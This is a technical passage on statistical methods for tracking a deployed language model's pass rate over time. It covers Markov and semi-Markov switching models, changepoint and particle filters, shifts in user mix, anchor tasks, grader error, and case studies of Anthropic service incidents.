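The simplest way to model switching between versions is a finite Markov chain with fixed daily probabilities. If each day a normal model has a 1% chance of becoming degraded and a degraded one has a 10% chance of recovering, degraded spells last ten days on average and the model is degraded about 9% of the time. Engineers have long tracked aircraft with filters built on such chains. Nemeth and colleagues note that these filters need a separate model for every combination of parameter values, so the number of models grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters.

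Fixed probabilities also imply that a version released yesterday is as likely to be replaced tomorrow as one that has been live for a month. If a provider releases versions at fairly regular intervals, the chance of a switch instead depends on the time since the last one, which makes the process semi-Markov.

An age counter $a_t$, the number of days since the last release, makes it Markov again. Each night the counter either goes up by one or returns to zero, and the chance of a return is the hazard

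$$h(d) = \frac{g(d)}{1 - G(d-1)},$$

where $g(d)$ is the probability that a version lasts exactly $d$ days and $G(d-1)$ is the probability that it lasts at most $d-1$. Suppose a provider's versions last between 21 and 40 days, with every length equally likely. The hazard is zero for the first 20 days, 5% on day 21, 9% on day 30 and 100% on day 40. A constant hazard with the same average would be about 3.3% every day, too high just after a release and too low later.

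The counter adds one integer to each particle's state. If the provider does not announce its releases, different particles hold different ages for the current release, and the filter weights them by how well they fit the observed outcomes.

### Staged rollouts

Providers often send a new version to a small share of traffic before extending it to everyone. If each request goes to the new version with probability $s_t$, the pass probability is

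$$r_t = (1-s_t)\, r^A_t + s_t\, r^B_t.$$

The state must then include the share and both levels. If the share rises on a schedule, the state must also include the schedule, because today's share can be the same whether the rollout is advancing or on hold.

Pass counts alone identify only the product of the new version's share of traffic and the difference in pass rate between versions. A drop of 1.5 points could mean that 10% of traffic goes to a version 15 points worse, or that all of it goes to a version 1.5 points worse. The distinction matters because the first case will become a 15-point drop if the rollout reaches all traffic. The drop is also hard to detect. At 50 tasks a day, it would take nearly two months of results to estimate a 1.5-point change to within 1.5 points either way.

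Faults can also affect only part of the traffic. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. If such a fault cut the pass rate on affected requests from 80% to 65%, the overall rate would fall only to 77.6%.

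Some providers assign model versions by account rather than by request. The operator's test account then shows either no change or the full change, and neither result matches the average change across users.

### Updates triggered by outcomes

Suppose a provider rolls back whenever the model passes fewer than 105 of the last 150 monitored tasks. The next state now depends on past outcomes, contrary to the assumption as the state-space model first stated it. But the operator has those outcomes, so the prediction step needs only a small change:

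$$p(x_t \mid y_{1:t-1}) = \int p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, y_{1:t-1})\, p(x_{t-1} \mid y_{1:t-1})\, dx_{t-1}.$$

On the morning after the total falls below 105, the operator sets the rollback probability close to one. The rest of the procedure, including the weight update, stays the same.

The recursion fails if the provider acts on evidence that the operator lacks and that depends on past reliability as well as present reliability. User complaints are an example, because they accumulate. Two particles may both have a reliability of 65% today, but in one the model has been at that level for three weeks, and in the other it reached that level yesterday. The provider is much more likely to roll back the first model tomorrow, because more complaints have accumulated. If complaints reflected only the present day's reliability, the operator could average over them and the Markov assumption would hold.

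An operator can add a complaint backlog to the state, let it grow with failures and fade with time, and make the rollback probability depend on it. This restores the Markov assumption only to the extent that the modeled backlog resembles the real one. The operator could also count complaints on a public issue tracker and treat the count as a further observation, so that the filter can check its backlog estimate against data. The model cannot capture decisions that depend on a provider's private tests or costs. For those, the operator can at most include a general probability that reliability jumps.

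### Particles that carry their whole history

Particles can also carry their full histories, so the operator need not work out a compact state. Lindsten, Jordan and Schön (2014), in *Particle Gibbs with Ancestor Sampling*, write the general non-Markovian model as

$$x_{t+1} \sim f(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}), \qquad y_t \sim g(y_t \mid x_{1:t}).$$

The filter runs much as before. Each particle draws its next state from $f$, given its own trajectory, and the filter multiplies the particle's weight by the likelihood $g$. Lindsten and colleagues note that models often become non-Markovian when someone removes part of the state, for example by averaging over it. An operator who tracks overall reliability and drops the version label removes part of the state.

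Path degeneracy would leave only about 50 distinct values for a transition rule that depends on reliability a year ago. Depending on reliability two weeks ago is safe because the filter resamples only a few times in that period. Rules that depend on the distant past need a compact summary of it, such as a stored version level.

To re-analyse a long record, Lindsten, Jordan and Schön (2018), in *Ancestor Sampling for Particle Gibbs*, run the filter over it repeatedly. Each pass keeps one trajectory from the previous pass and, at every step, draws a new past for the rest of that trajectory. The pasts still merge, but into a history that differs from the retained trajectory, so successive passes explore different histories. To score a candidate past, the method must compute how well it fits all the later states and outcomes. Lindsten and colleagues point out that generating one full trajectory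 by such backward calculations takes time proportional to the square of the record's length. If the influence of the past fades, the calculation can stop after a few steps. The resulting error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps when the influence fades exponentially, and even one step was sometimes enough in their experiments. The method suits a monthly review of past reliability better than the evening update.

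### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case where several of these problems occurred together. In April 2026, the company traced complaints about its coding agent to three changes.

| Change | Dates | Models affected | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | User feedback |
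| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning in sessions once idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | A fix |
| System prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A broader set of evaluations |

The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, and the third began six days after the second ended. Anthropic writes that their combined effect looked like broad and inconsistent degradation because the changes reached different slices of traffic on different schedules. At first, neither internal use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems.

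The service switched configuration six times in 47 days, counting the start and end of each change separately. If the daily chance of a switch were a constant 1%, the probability of six or more in that time would be about one in 100,000. Three of the six were reversals, which are more likely under a model with stored levels than under one with independent jumps. User reports prompted the first reversal, so its timing depended on evidence that a monitor using only graded tasks would not have had.

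A state for this case would hold a base level and three on–off switches. If the effects add on the logit scale, four numbers describe all eight combinations, and the overlap does little harm to a later analysis that uses the dates. An operator with 50 tasks a day would have had about 1,100 outcomes with the lower effort alone and 600 with the bug as well. At a pass rate near 80%, comparing the two groups would estimate the bug's effect with a standard error of about two points. The prompt change is harder to measure because it was live for only four days, or 200 tasks, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points before allowing for uncertainty in the baseline. One of Anthropic's evaluations showed a 3% drop from that change. Opus 4.7 had no earlier baseline because Anthropic released it with the new prompt in place.

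Whether a tracker detected the changes would also have depended on how it ran its tasks. The changes did not affect Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software calls the models, so a tracker that sent its tasks there would not have detected them. A tracker that ran Claude Code but opened a new session for each task would probably have missed the bug, which appeared only in sessions that had been left idle.

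### Online changepoint filters

If reliability is constant between updates, the operator can track the date of the last change instead of a drifting level. Ross cites several such filters from 2007, including one by Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu and another by Ryan Adams and David MacKay. For every possible date $r$ of the last change, the filter stores a probability $q_t(r)$ and an estimate based only on outcomes since then. When a new count arrives, the probability of each existing date becomes

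$$q_{t+1}(r) \propto (1-h)\, q_t(r)\, p(y_{t+1} \mid y_{r+1:t}),$$

where $h$ is the chance of a change. The filter also adds one new date, with probability proportional to $h$ times the probability of the count under a fresh start. For pass counts, a beta distribution makes every term exact, and the list grows by only one entry a day.

Suppose a model has passed 1,200 of 1,500 tasks over 30 days and then passes 33, 32 and 33 of 50 on the next three days. Let $h$ be 1%, and let a fresh start have a beta distribution with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of about 14 points. The count of 33 on the first of these days has a probability of 0.9% under the old level and 4.4% under a fresh start. The probability of a change is therefore about 5% after the first day, 46% after the second and 86% after the third.

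This is much faster than the random walk with jumps, partly because the old level cannot drift downwards to fit the bad days. But keeping the level fixed between changes causes errors if reliability really does drift, because the filter can then fit gradual movement only by adding changes that didn't happen. A particle filter can combine the two models by giving each particle a date of last change and a level that drifts slowly after that date.

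### Ross's filter for processes that recover

An ordinary changepoint filter discards the old level after each change. Ross adds a regime to which the process can return. This regime represents acceptable operation, and its reference distribution is learned in advance and then held fixed. The other regimes are temporary departures, each with its own unknown level. The filter updates the joint probability of the current regime and its start date, using separate hazards for the two kinds of regime, so it includes semi-Markov timing. Its main output is the probability that the process is currently operating acceptably.

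Ross gives an example with batches of 500 manufactured items, of which 1% are normally defective. The defect rate rises to 1.5% after batch 50, returns to 1% after batch 100 and rises to 2% after batch 150. The filter detects the first fault after 11 batches, the recovery after 15 and the larger second fault after 3. This is one simulated sequence, but it shows how strongly the detection delay depends on the size of the change.

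A larger test uses 1,000 simulated sequences of times between failures. The failure rate changes every 50 observations, from 10 to 40, back to 10, and then to 50.

| | Ross's filter | Standard changepoint method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean delay, first fault | 6.57 observations | 7.70 |
| Mean delay, recovery | 4.56 | 5.55 |
| Mean delay, second fault | 5.66 | 6.33 |
| False signals per sequence | 0.54 | 0.37 |

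The filter detects the change about one observation sooner, with somewhat more false signals. These delays do not transfer directly to an AI service. The failure rate quadruples or quintuples in this test, while a fall in reliability from 80% to 65% raises it by a factor of only 1.75. The smaller change is harder to detect, but a day of graded tasks supplies 50 outcomes, while each observation in this test is a single waiting time.

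Gradual faults take longer to detect. When the failure rate climbed steadily over 50 observations instead of jumping, the mean delay was about 23 observations from the start of the climb. A more serious weakness is that the filter often missed decreases when its prior assumed increases. When the failure rate fell to 5, it missed the first episode in 76.9% of sequences and the second in 44.4%. An operator who cares only about degradation could accept this, but an accurate estimate after an improved release requires a prior that covers both increases and decreases.

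Ross's model also requires the service to return to normal after each departure before another begins. The Claude Code case would violate this rule because the service went from lower effort alone, to lower effort with the bug, to the bug alone. When a provider permanently replaces a model, the fixed reference still describes the old model, so the operator must collect a new reference.

### How often served models change

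The jump probability should come from data, and researchers have begun to collect some. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each an address where a provider serves a particular model. They sent each endpoint the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely first tokens (words or pieces of words). These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over adjacent windows of 24 samples. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices.

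The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 at Fireworks, 1.9 at Lambda and 0.4 at xAI. OpenAI's endpoints showed none in 6.9 endpoint-years, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The count is uncertain without confirmation, though the strict threshold makes false detections less likely than missed changes.

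Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. The method in a 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the output. It searches for prompts on which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model makes one of them clearly more likely. Over 23 days, it found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints. One provider, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes in its changelog, which showed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

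The model behind a name changes more often when the name is meant to point to the latest version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the model behind DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat` changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months.

| What was observed | Changes | Rate per year | Average daily chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 endpoints, more than four months | 37 | 0.86 | 0.24% |
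| 53 endpoints, 23 days | 8 | 2.4 | 0.66% |
| `deepseek-chat`, 19 months | 10 | about 6 | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, 4 March to 20 April 2026 | 6 | about 47 | 13% |

The last row covers a period chosen because something had gone wrong, so it overstates the usual rate for Claude Code. Across the other rows, the daily chance still varies by a factor of seven. A jump probability of 1% is a reasonable starting point for a model name that always points to the latest version, but it is too high for most of the endpoints in the first study.

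### How far scores move between releases

How often a model is updated does not determine how much the updates matter. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured changes between successive releases in the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families of open models. It scored three generations of each family on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and safety, using 200 fixed questions per benchmark and three prompt wordings. This gave 40 changes in score.

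The mean absolute change was 8.00 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 expected from sampling noise alone under the study's simplified noise model. Scores fell in 47.5% of the cases, so a jump prior should be nearly symmetrical. The median absolute change, calculated from the scores Fan and colleagues list, was 5.7 points, but four changes exceeded 20. Qwen's truthfulness score fell from 51.3% to 24.7% in one release, and Gemma's score on a bias benchmark rose from 30.3% to 65.0% in another.

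The root mean square of the 40 changes is about 11 points, or about 0.45 on the logit scale for scores near 55%. This supports a τ of about 0.5 for a new generation. A normal distribution would make changes above 20 points too rare, so a distribution with heavier tails would be better.

The evidence covers only models with up to 12 billion parameters and uses modified versions of most of the benchmarks. New generations also differ more than routine updates do. A change to serving software or a system prompt may have a much smaller effect, like the 3% drop in Anthropic's evaluation. An operator could use a mixture of small jumps, with a standard deviation of perhaps 0.15, and large jumps.

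### Release dates, detected changes and resets

A filter works better when the operator signals that an update has happened. The table compares ways of doing this for the fall from 80% to 65%, with σ at 0.05, jumps of size 0.5 and daily results that match the true pass rate. The last column shows the effect of a false signal by giving the interval after one day if reliability stayed at 80%. All figures are approximate.

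| Treatment of the update | Estimate after 1 day | After 3 days | After 7 days | 95% interval after 1 day if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps only | 78% | 74% | 70% | 76% to 84% |
| 1% chance of a jump every day | 78% | 72% | 66% | 76% to 84% |
| Detector flag, 68% chance of a jump | 70% | 67% | 66% | 71% to 87% |
| Known release date, 50% chance of a jump | 71% | 67% | 66% | 72% to 86% |
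| Full reset | 65% | 65% | 65% | 67% to 89% |

A release date helps most in the first few days, when the filter would otherwise treat bad results as chance. But providers publish dates selectively. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that eight kept a public changelog. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) documented changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and two offered a machine-readable changelog. None let an outsider verify that the served model was the one the provider had evaluated. The operator should record any version numbers the service reports, because a new number gives warning of a change, but an unchanged number is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

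Detectors like those Chauvin and colleagues built can fill part of this gap. Suppose a detector flags 90% of real changes on the day they happen and gives a false flag one day in 1,000. If changes occur on 0.24% of days, a flag raises the probability of a change to about 68%, the figure in the table. A flag does not show whether the model became better or worse, or whether its reliability changed at all. It should therefore only raise the filter's probability of a jump, and the graded outcomes should determine the direction. A flag that arrives a day late is still useful, because the operator can rerun the previous day's update with the higher probability.

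A full reset discards everything the filter has learned. Its estimate is right on average from the first day, but the 95% interval after that day runs from about 51% to 77%. If the update changed nothing, the filter needs about nine days to return to within a tenth of its former precision. A reset makes sense when the provider has replaced the model with an unrelated one, as in the Mistral case. Even then, the operator should keep a record of the old version's level in case the provider brings it back.

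## Changing users, tasks and graders

A deployed model's pass rate can fall when the provider has changed nothing. Suppose a service has two groups of users, and the model passes 90% of the tasks that developers send and 60% of those that accountants send. In March, developers send 80% of the tasks, so overall reliability is

$$0.80 \times 0.90 + 0.20 \times 0.60 = 0.84.$$

By June, many accountants have joined, and each group sends half of the tasks. This mix shift has changed overall reliability to 0.75, although the model handles each group's tasks exactly as well as before.

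A filter that tracks the overall rate would follow the fall correctly, because users are getting fewer passes per task. But it would be a mistake to blame the model and ask for a rollback, which wouldn't help. A mix shift can also hide real damage. Suppose an update then lowers both groups' pass rates by three points while the developers' share recovers to 60%. Overall reliability is 0.60 × 0.87 + 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.75, the same as before, even though both groups are getting worse results.

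### Lumpability

Overall reliability also tends to violate the Markov assumption, even when the detailed state behind it does not. Suppose the mix of users is either 80/20 or 50/50 and the model is either normal or degraded, with degradation lowering reliability by nine points for each group. Overall reliability then has three possible values.

| | Normal model | Degraded model |
|---|---|---|
| 80/20 mix | 0.84 | 0.75 |
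| 50/50 mix | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Each day, an 80/20 mix has a 1% chance of becoming 50/50, and a 50/50 mix has a 2% chance of changing back. A normal model has a 1% chance of becoming degraded, and a degraded one has a 10% chance of recovering. The mix and the model together form a Markov chain with four states, two of which give an overall reliability of 0.75. The chance of returning to 0.84 the next day is about 2% if only the mix has shifted and about 10% if only the model is degraded.

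Lumpability is the condition under which a summary of a Markov process is itself Markov. A summary sorts the detailed states into blocks, here the three values of overall reliability. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2018), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, give the standard theorem. The summary is Markov from every starting distribution exactly when any two states $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the same block have the same total probability of moving into each block $B$:

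$$\sum_{x' \in B} p(x' \mid x_1) = \sum_{x' \in B} p(x' \mid x_2).$$

Their example of a chain that passes is the weather in an imaginary country, where the chance of sun tomorrow is one in four after either rain or snow. A forecaster can merge rain and snow into "bad weather" without predicting sun any less accurately. The reliability example fails because 2% and 10% differ.

Because of this failure, the chance that overall reliability changes depends on its history as well as its current value. On the first day after a fall from 0.84 to 0.75, a degraded model and a mix shift are equally likely explanations, and the chance of a return to 0.84 the next day is about 6%. After 30 days at 0.75, a degraded model would probably have recovered, so a mix shift is more likely and the chance of a return the next day is under 3%. Adding yesterday's reliability to the state would not fix this, because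 the chance depends on how long reliability has been at 0.75. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (Geiger and Temmel, 2012) studies summaries that become Markov once they include the last $k$ steps, and gives examples for which no $k$ is enough.

If the two groups' reliabilities never changed, overall reliability would pass the test, because it would equal 0.60 plus 0.30 times the developers' share, and each value would correspond to exactly one mix. But Geiger and Temmel cite a proof that lumpable chains are "nowhere dense" among Markov chains, which means roughly that a tiny change in the transition probabilities usually destroys this property.

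However, exact lumpability is stricter than an operator needs. Atay and colleagues prove that the memory in a summary cannot exceed the extra information that the detailed state gives about the summary's next value. An operator can therefore test whether the separate group figures improve the forecast of tomorrow's overall rate. If they don't, tracking only the overall rate does little harm to that forecast.

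### Tracking each group

Atay and colleagues also show how to restore the Markov property in a simulation of 100 people who copy or oppose one another's opinions. They form two communities of 50 and mostly interact within their own. The total number of people who hold a given opinion is not Markov, but the pair of counts, one for each community, is. This pair has only 2,601 possible values, compared with $2^{100}$ for the full list of opinions.

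For a deployed model, the corresponding state holds one logit per group and the groups' shares. The operator can usually read the shares from request logs. With 10,000 requests a day, the standard error of a share is at most half a percentage point, so only the group reliabilities need particles. The operator then combines them with stated weights $w_g$:

$$R_t = \sum_g w_g\, r_{g,t}.$$

An operator needs two reliability figures. Weighting by current shares gives the reliability that users experience, which is 0.75 in June. Weighting by March's shares gives 0.84, which shows that the model has not changed.

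If the mix of users and the model both change, the operator can divide the fall in reliability between them. Suppose developers' reliability also drops from 0.90 to 0.86, so that overall reliability falls by 11 points to 0.73. The model accounts for 2.6 points of the fall, which is the 4-point drop multiplied by developers' average share of 65%. The mix accounts for the other 8.4 points, which is the 30-point change in share multiplied by the average gap in reliability between the groups, 28 points.

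Survey statisticians call this kind of reweighting poststratification. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used it with a sample of 5.1 million web pages to estimate what share contain AI-generated text. They found such text on 27.5% of pages in the least connected part of the web and 11.6% in the most connected. The two parts differ in language, page length and type of site, so they recalculated both figures for a common mix of pages. The results were 26.7% and 11.1%, so those differences explained very little of the gap. In other cases a difference in mix can explain nearly all of a gap, as it does for the developers and accountants.

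Tracking groups separately requires more data. The table shows the typical error of one day's estimates, in percentage points, for two ways of dividing 50 tasks.

| Developer and accountant tasks | Developers | Accountants | Average with 50/50 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 10 | 4.7 | 15.5 | 8.1 |
| 25 and 25 | 6.0 | 9.8 | 5.7 |

An operator who keeps testing in March's proportions but reports with June's weights needs about twice as many tasks for the same precision. The number of groups affects precision more. With ten groups and five tasks a day for each, a settled filter with a drift rate of 0.1 has a 95% interval of about 68% to 88% for a group whose reliability is 80%. If all 50 daily tasks went to one group, the interval would be 74% to 85%.

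The groups can share information if the operator writes each one's logit as a common level plus a deviation:

$$x_{g,t} = m_t + d_{g,t}.$$

A model update mostly changes $m_t$, which the filter can estimate using all 50 tasks. The deviations $d_{g,t}$ change slowly, so the filter can average them over months. This approach works poorly if an update helps one group and hurts another.

The loss of effective particles is moderate. Under the same normal approximation as before, about 72% of the particles remain effective after an ordinary day with two groups of 25 tasks each, and about 44% with ten groups of five tasks each.

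### How much user populations differ

Real user populations differ a great deal in what they ask. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They grouped the English prompts by period, region and type of user, defining user type by how early a person started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day. Their framework, LENS, covers 192 pairings of a training set from one group with test prompts from another.

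For each pairing, they fine-tuned one copy of a small open model on the first slice and another on data that included the slice under test. GPT-4o then judged which copy gave better answers to 100 of the test prompts. Repeating this with three base models produced 81 models trained on mismatched slices. MAUVE, the similarity score in the table, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for more similar collections of text.

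| Slices that differ by | Similarity of prompts | Comparisons the mismatched model lost | Comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random samples from the whole collection had a similarity of 0.96, so all three kinds of shift are real. The loss rates are harder to interpret. In their abstract, Seegmiller and Preum report "large performance drops (73% average loss)", but this is the average share of comparisons lost, and a pass rate could fall much less. Lower similarity also did not always mean more losses, since types of user differed less than periods did but produced twice the losses. This is partly because the two models' training data overlapped in the tests over time, where the second copy trained on everything up to the test period. For users and regions, the training sets came from separate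 groups.

A win rate of only 1% or 2% is still surprising when the two models differ only in which 5,000 or 10,000 prompts they were trained on. The result needs replication, ideally with human judges. The study also changes the model's training, whereas an operator wants to know how one unchanged model performs for different users. It supports tracking reliability separately by region and usage pattern, but does not show whether a gap as wide as 90% versus 60% is common.

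### A weaker model or harder tasks

Tasks can also become harder within a group. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts for each kind of shift and found that later prompts tended to be longer, with more instructions about format. In the Rasch model, outcomes depend only on ability minus difficulty. If the pass rate falls from 80% to 69%, ability may have dropped by 0.6 or the average task may have become 0.6 harder. Even unlimited outcomes from live tasks alone could not distinguish the two.

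A filter will divide the change between the two anyway. If ability and difficulty follow independent random walks with drift rates $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_b$, the share of any change that the filter attributes to ability is

$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_b^2}.$$

If the operator assumes that the model and task difficulty drift at equal rates, the filter attributes half of the fall in the pass rate to the model. If the operator assumes that difficulty drifts twice as fast, the filter attributes a fifth to the model. The split comes entirely from the assumption, but a correctly built filter at least reports the uncertainty. With both drift rates at 0.1, knowing the pass rate exactly for 100 days would still leave a 95% interval of about 50% to 94% for reliability on tasks of the original difficulty.

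### Anchor tasks

The standard way to separate ability from difficulty is to give the model a fixed set of tasks every day. Their difficulty stays the same, so a change in their pass rate suggests that the model has changed. Education researchers use repeated questions, called anchors, to compare exams from different years.

Suppose an operator grades a model on 25 anchor tasks and 25 fresh user tasks a day. Over two months, the pass rate falls from 80% to 69% on fresh tasks and from 80% to 79% on anchors. On the logit scale, harder tasks account for about nine-tenths of the fall on fresh tasks. The comparison takes time because, with 750 anchor outcomes a month, the difference between two months' pass rates has a standard error of about two percentage points.

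Anchors stop working if the model trains on them. This could happen because the operator sends the same prompts to the provider every day, or because the anchors come from published benchmarks, whose questions are widely available online. If a new version has memorised the anchors, its pass rate on them might rise from 80% to 90% while its rate on fresh tasks stays at 80%. The filter would then wrongly estimate that the model had improved and that users' tasks had become harder. Memorisation can also hide a decline, because the model keeps passing the anchors while getting worse at other tasks. To check for memorisation, the operator can write new tasks of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them than on the anchors.

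Anchors also become less relevant as users change. A set that the operator wrote for developers in March doesn't measure how reliable the model is for accountants in June. Replacing five of 50 anchors each month would renew the whole set in ten months. Before each replacement, the operator needs to run the new tasks alongside the old ones on the same version of the model to put their difficulties on the same scale.

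### The wording of an anchor

An anchor's difficulty depends on its exact wording. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Wording Effect*, using a system called BenchDrift. They took 500 problems each from GSM8K, MATH-Hard and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). One language model reworded each problem, a second discarded any version whose answer had changed, and a third graded the results. About 20 rewordings per problem remained. Eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters answered every version once, at a setting that removes random variation.

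On average, the share of problems a model answered correctly under at least one wording was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it answered correctly under every wording. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems, but it got 99.2% right in at least one version and 38.2% right in all of them. These extremes exaggerate the effect on an ordinary score, because the model has many chances to fail each problem. If a model had an independent 5% chance of failing each rewording, it would answer all of 20 rewordings correctly for only 36% of problems.

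The results for particular kinds of rewording are more useful to an operator. The models lost 48.9% of their originally correct answers when a problem was broken into a series of smaller questions, and 11.7% when whitespace was added. The most damaging changes were broadly the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. Thakur and colleagues did not check the rewordings or grades against human judgement, so some of the lost answers may be due to rewordings that made the problem unclear.

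Even a small change to the template around an anchor can change the anchor's difficulty, so the operator should store the full text that the model receives and treat any edit as a new task. A model update can also flip answers to particular wordings without changing general ability. Using several wordings of each problem averages out some of these flips. In the BenchDrift data, five wordings revealed 74% of the problems whose result changed under the full set of wordings, compared with 30% for a single rewording. But five different problems usually give more information about general ability than five wordings of one problem.

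### When daily totals vary too little

Repeating a fixed set also changes how much the daily total varies. Suppose a panel has 25 tasks that the model passes 95% of the time and 25 that it passes 17% of the time. The expected total is 28 passes out of 50. For independent attempts with pass probabilities $p_j$ and an average of $\bar p$, the variance of the total is

$$\sum_j p_j(1-p_j) = n\bar p(1-\bar p) - \sum_j (p_j - \bar p)^2.$$

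The binomial variance, $n\bar p(1-\bar p)$, is 12.3, but differences between tasks reduce it by 7.6. The daily count is therefore under-dispersed, with a standard deviation of 2.2 passes instead of 3.5. A day with 21 passes or fewer would occur by chance about once a month under the binomial, but about once in three years with this panel. A filter that assumes the binomial would therefore underweight strong evidence of a decline.

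Despite its smaller variance, this panel is worse at detecting a fall in ability than a panel of 50 tasks that the model passes 56% of the time. If ability falls by 0.5 on the logit scale, this panel's expected total drops by 2.2 passes, or one standard deviation. The 50-task panel's would drop by 6.2 passes, or nearly 1.8 standard deviations. The task-by-task likelihood accounts for both the lower noise and the weaker response to ability.

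A fixed panel also gives a poor estimate of the level of reliability. If the operator draws 50 tasks at random from a large pool split equally between these two kinds, the panel's average pass probability typically differs from the pool's by 5.5 points. Repeating the panel every day does not reduce that error. An operator who wants to estimate the level as well as the changes should include a fixed offset for the panel in the model and estimate it from fresh tasks.

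### When they vary too much

Outcomes from the same user tend to resemble one another, which makes totals more variable than the binomial. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often send variations on one template, and a model that fails one variation will probably fail the rest. If each user contributes $m$ outcomes and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance is larger by a factor of

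$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With ten users, five tasks each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the 50 outcomes contain about as much information as 28 independent ones. A filter that treats them as 50 independent outcomes will react too strongly to each day's results. With a drift rate of 0.1, its 95% interval will contain the true reliability only about 90% of the time.

This calculation assumes new users every day. If the same ten users return, their peculiarities persist, so yesterday's failures predict today's even when overall reliability is known. Outcomes are then no longer conditionally independent, and the operator must model a separate effect for each recurring user. For clusters that last only a day, the operator can divide the log-likelihood by 1.8 before adding it to a particle's log weight. A beta-binomial likelihood, which lets the pass probability vary between clusters,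 is more exact. Taking one task from each user avoids the problem.

### Sticky routing at Anthropic in 2025

Infrastructure can create clusters too. Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) dates one fault from 5 August to 4 September. According to Anthropic's later postmortem, the service was sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

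The routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. That figure does not measure how much each person was affected. Because the routing was sticky, some users got many degraded answers while others got none.

The effect of misrouting on a tracker depends on how it groups tasks into sessions. Suppose 16% of new sessions go to the wrong server and stay there, and that this cuts their pass rate from 80% to 65%. The size of the drop is only an illustration because Anthropic did not publish the effect. If the tracker runs 50 tasks a day, the standard deviation of daily passes is 2.9 with each task in its own session, 3.2 with five sessions of ten tasks, and 4.0 with one session of 50. With a single session, the tracker would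 show nothing unusual on about five days in six and a fall of 15 points on the other. Separate sessions are better for estimating the average effect across the service.

No design would have caught the fault in its first weeks from pass counts alone. With the same illustrative loss, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers overall reliability by 0.12 points. At 50 tasks a day, an operator would need about six years of data to reduce the standard error to that size.

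The fault also varied widely by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock but affecting less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. An operator who uses the model through several platforms should therefore treat each platform as a separate group.

Two other bugs overlapped with this one. A misconfiguration on some servers occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug sometimes made the system drop the most probable next token. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A task would still pass after such a recovery, so counting stray characters might have revealed the misconfiguration sooner than counting failed tasks. Anthropic has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

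### Graders that make mistakes

Every outcome also depends on a grader, which may be a person, a test program or another language model. A grader's sensitivity, Se, is the share of good answers that it passes. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of bad answers that it fails. If true reliability is $r$, the rate of recorded passes is

$$q = \text{Se}\, r + (1-\text{Sp})(1-r).$$

At a reliability of 0.80, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 passes 78% of answers. If an update makes the grader stricter, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the pass rate falls to 73% even though the deployed model has not changed. An operator who still corrects for the old error rates would estimate reliability at about 0.74. If the grader is a language model behind an API, its provider can make such an update without notice.

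A particle filter can include grader error by using $q$ in place of $r$ in the likelihood, but the operator has to supply the error rates, estimated from regraded answers. Suppose people regrade 250 answers and find 200 good and 50 bad. With the first grader's error rates, uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity would give the corrected reliability a standard error of about 1.8 points. This error affects every day alike, so it affects the estimated level of reliability much more than estimated changes in it.

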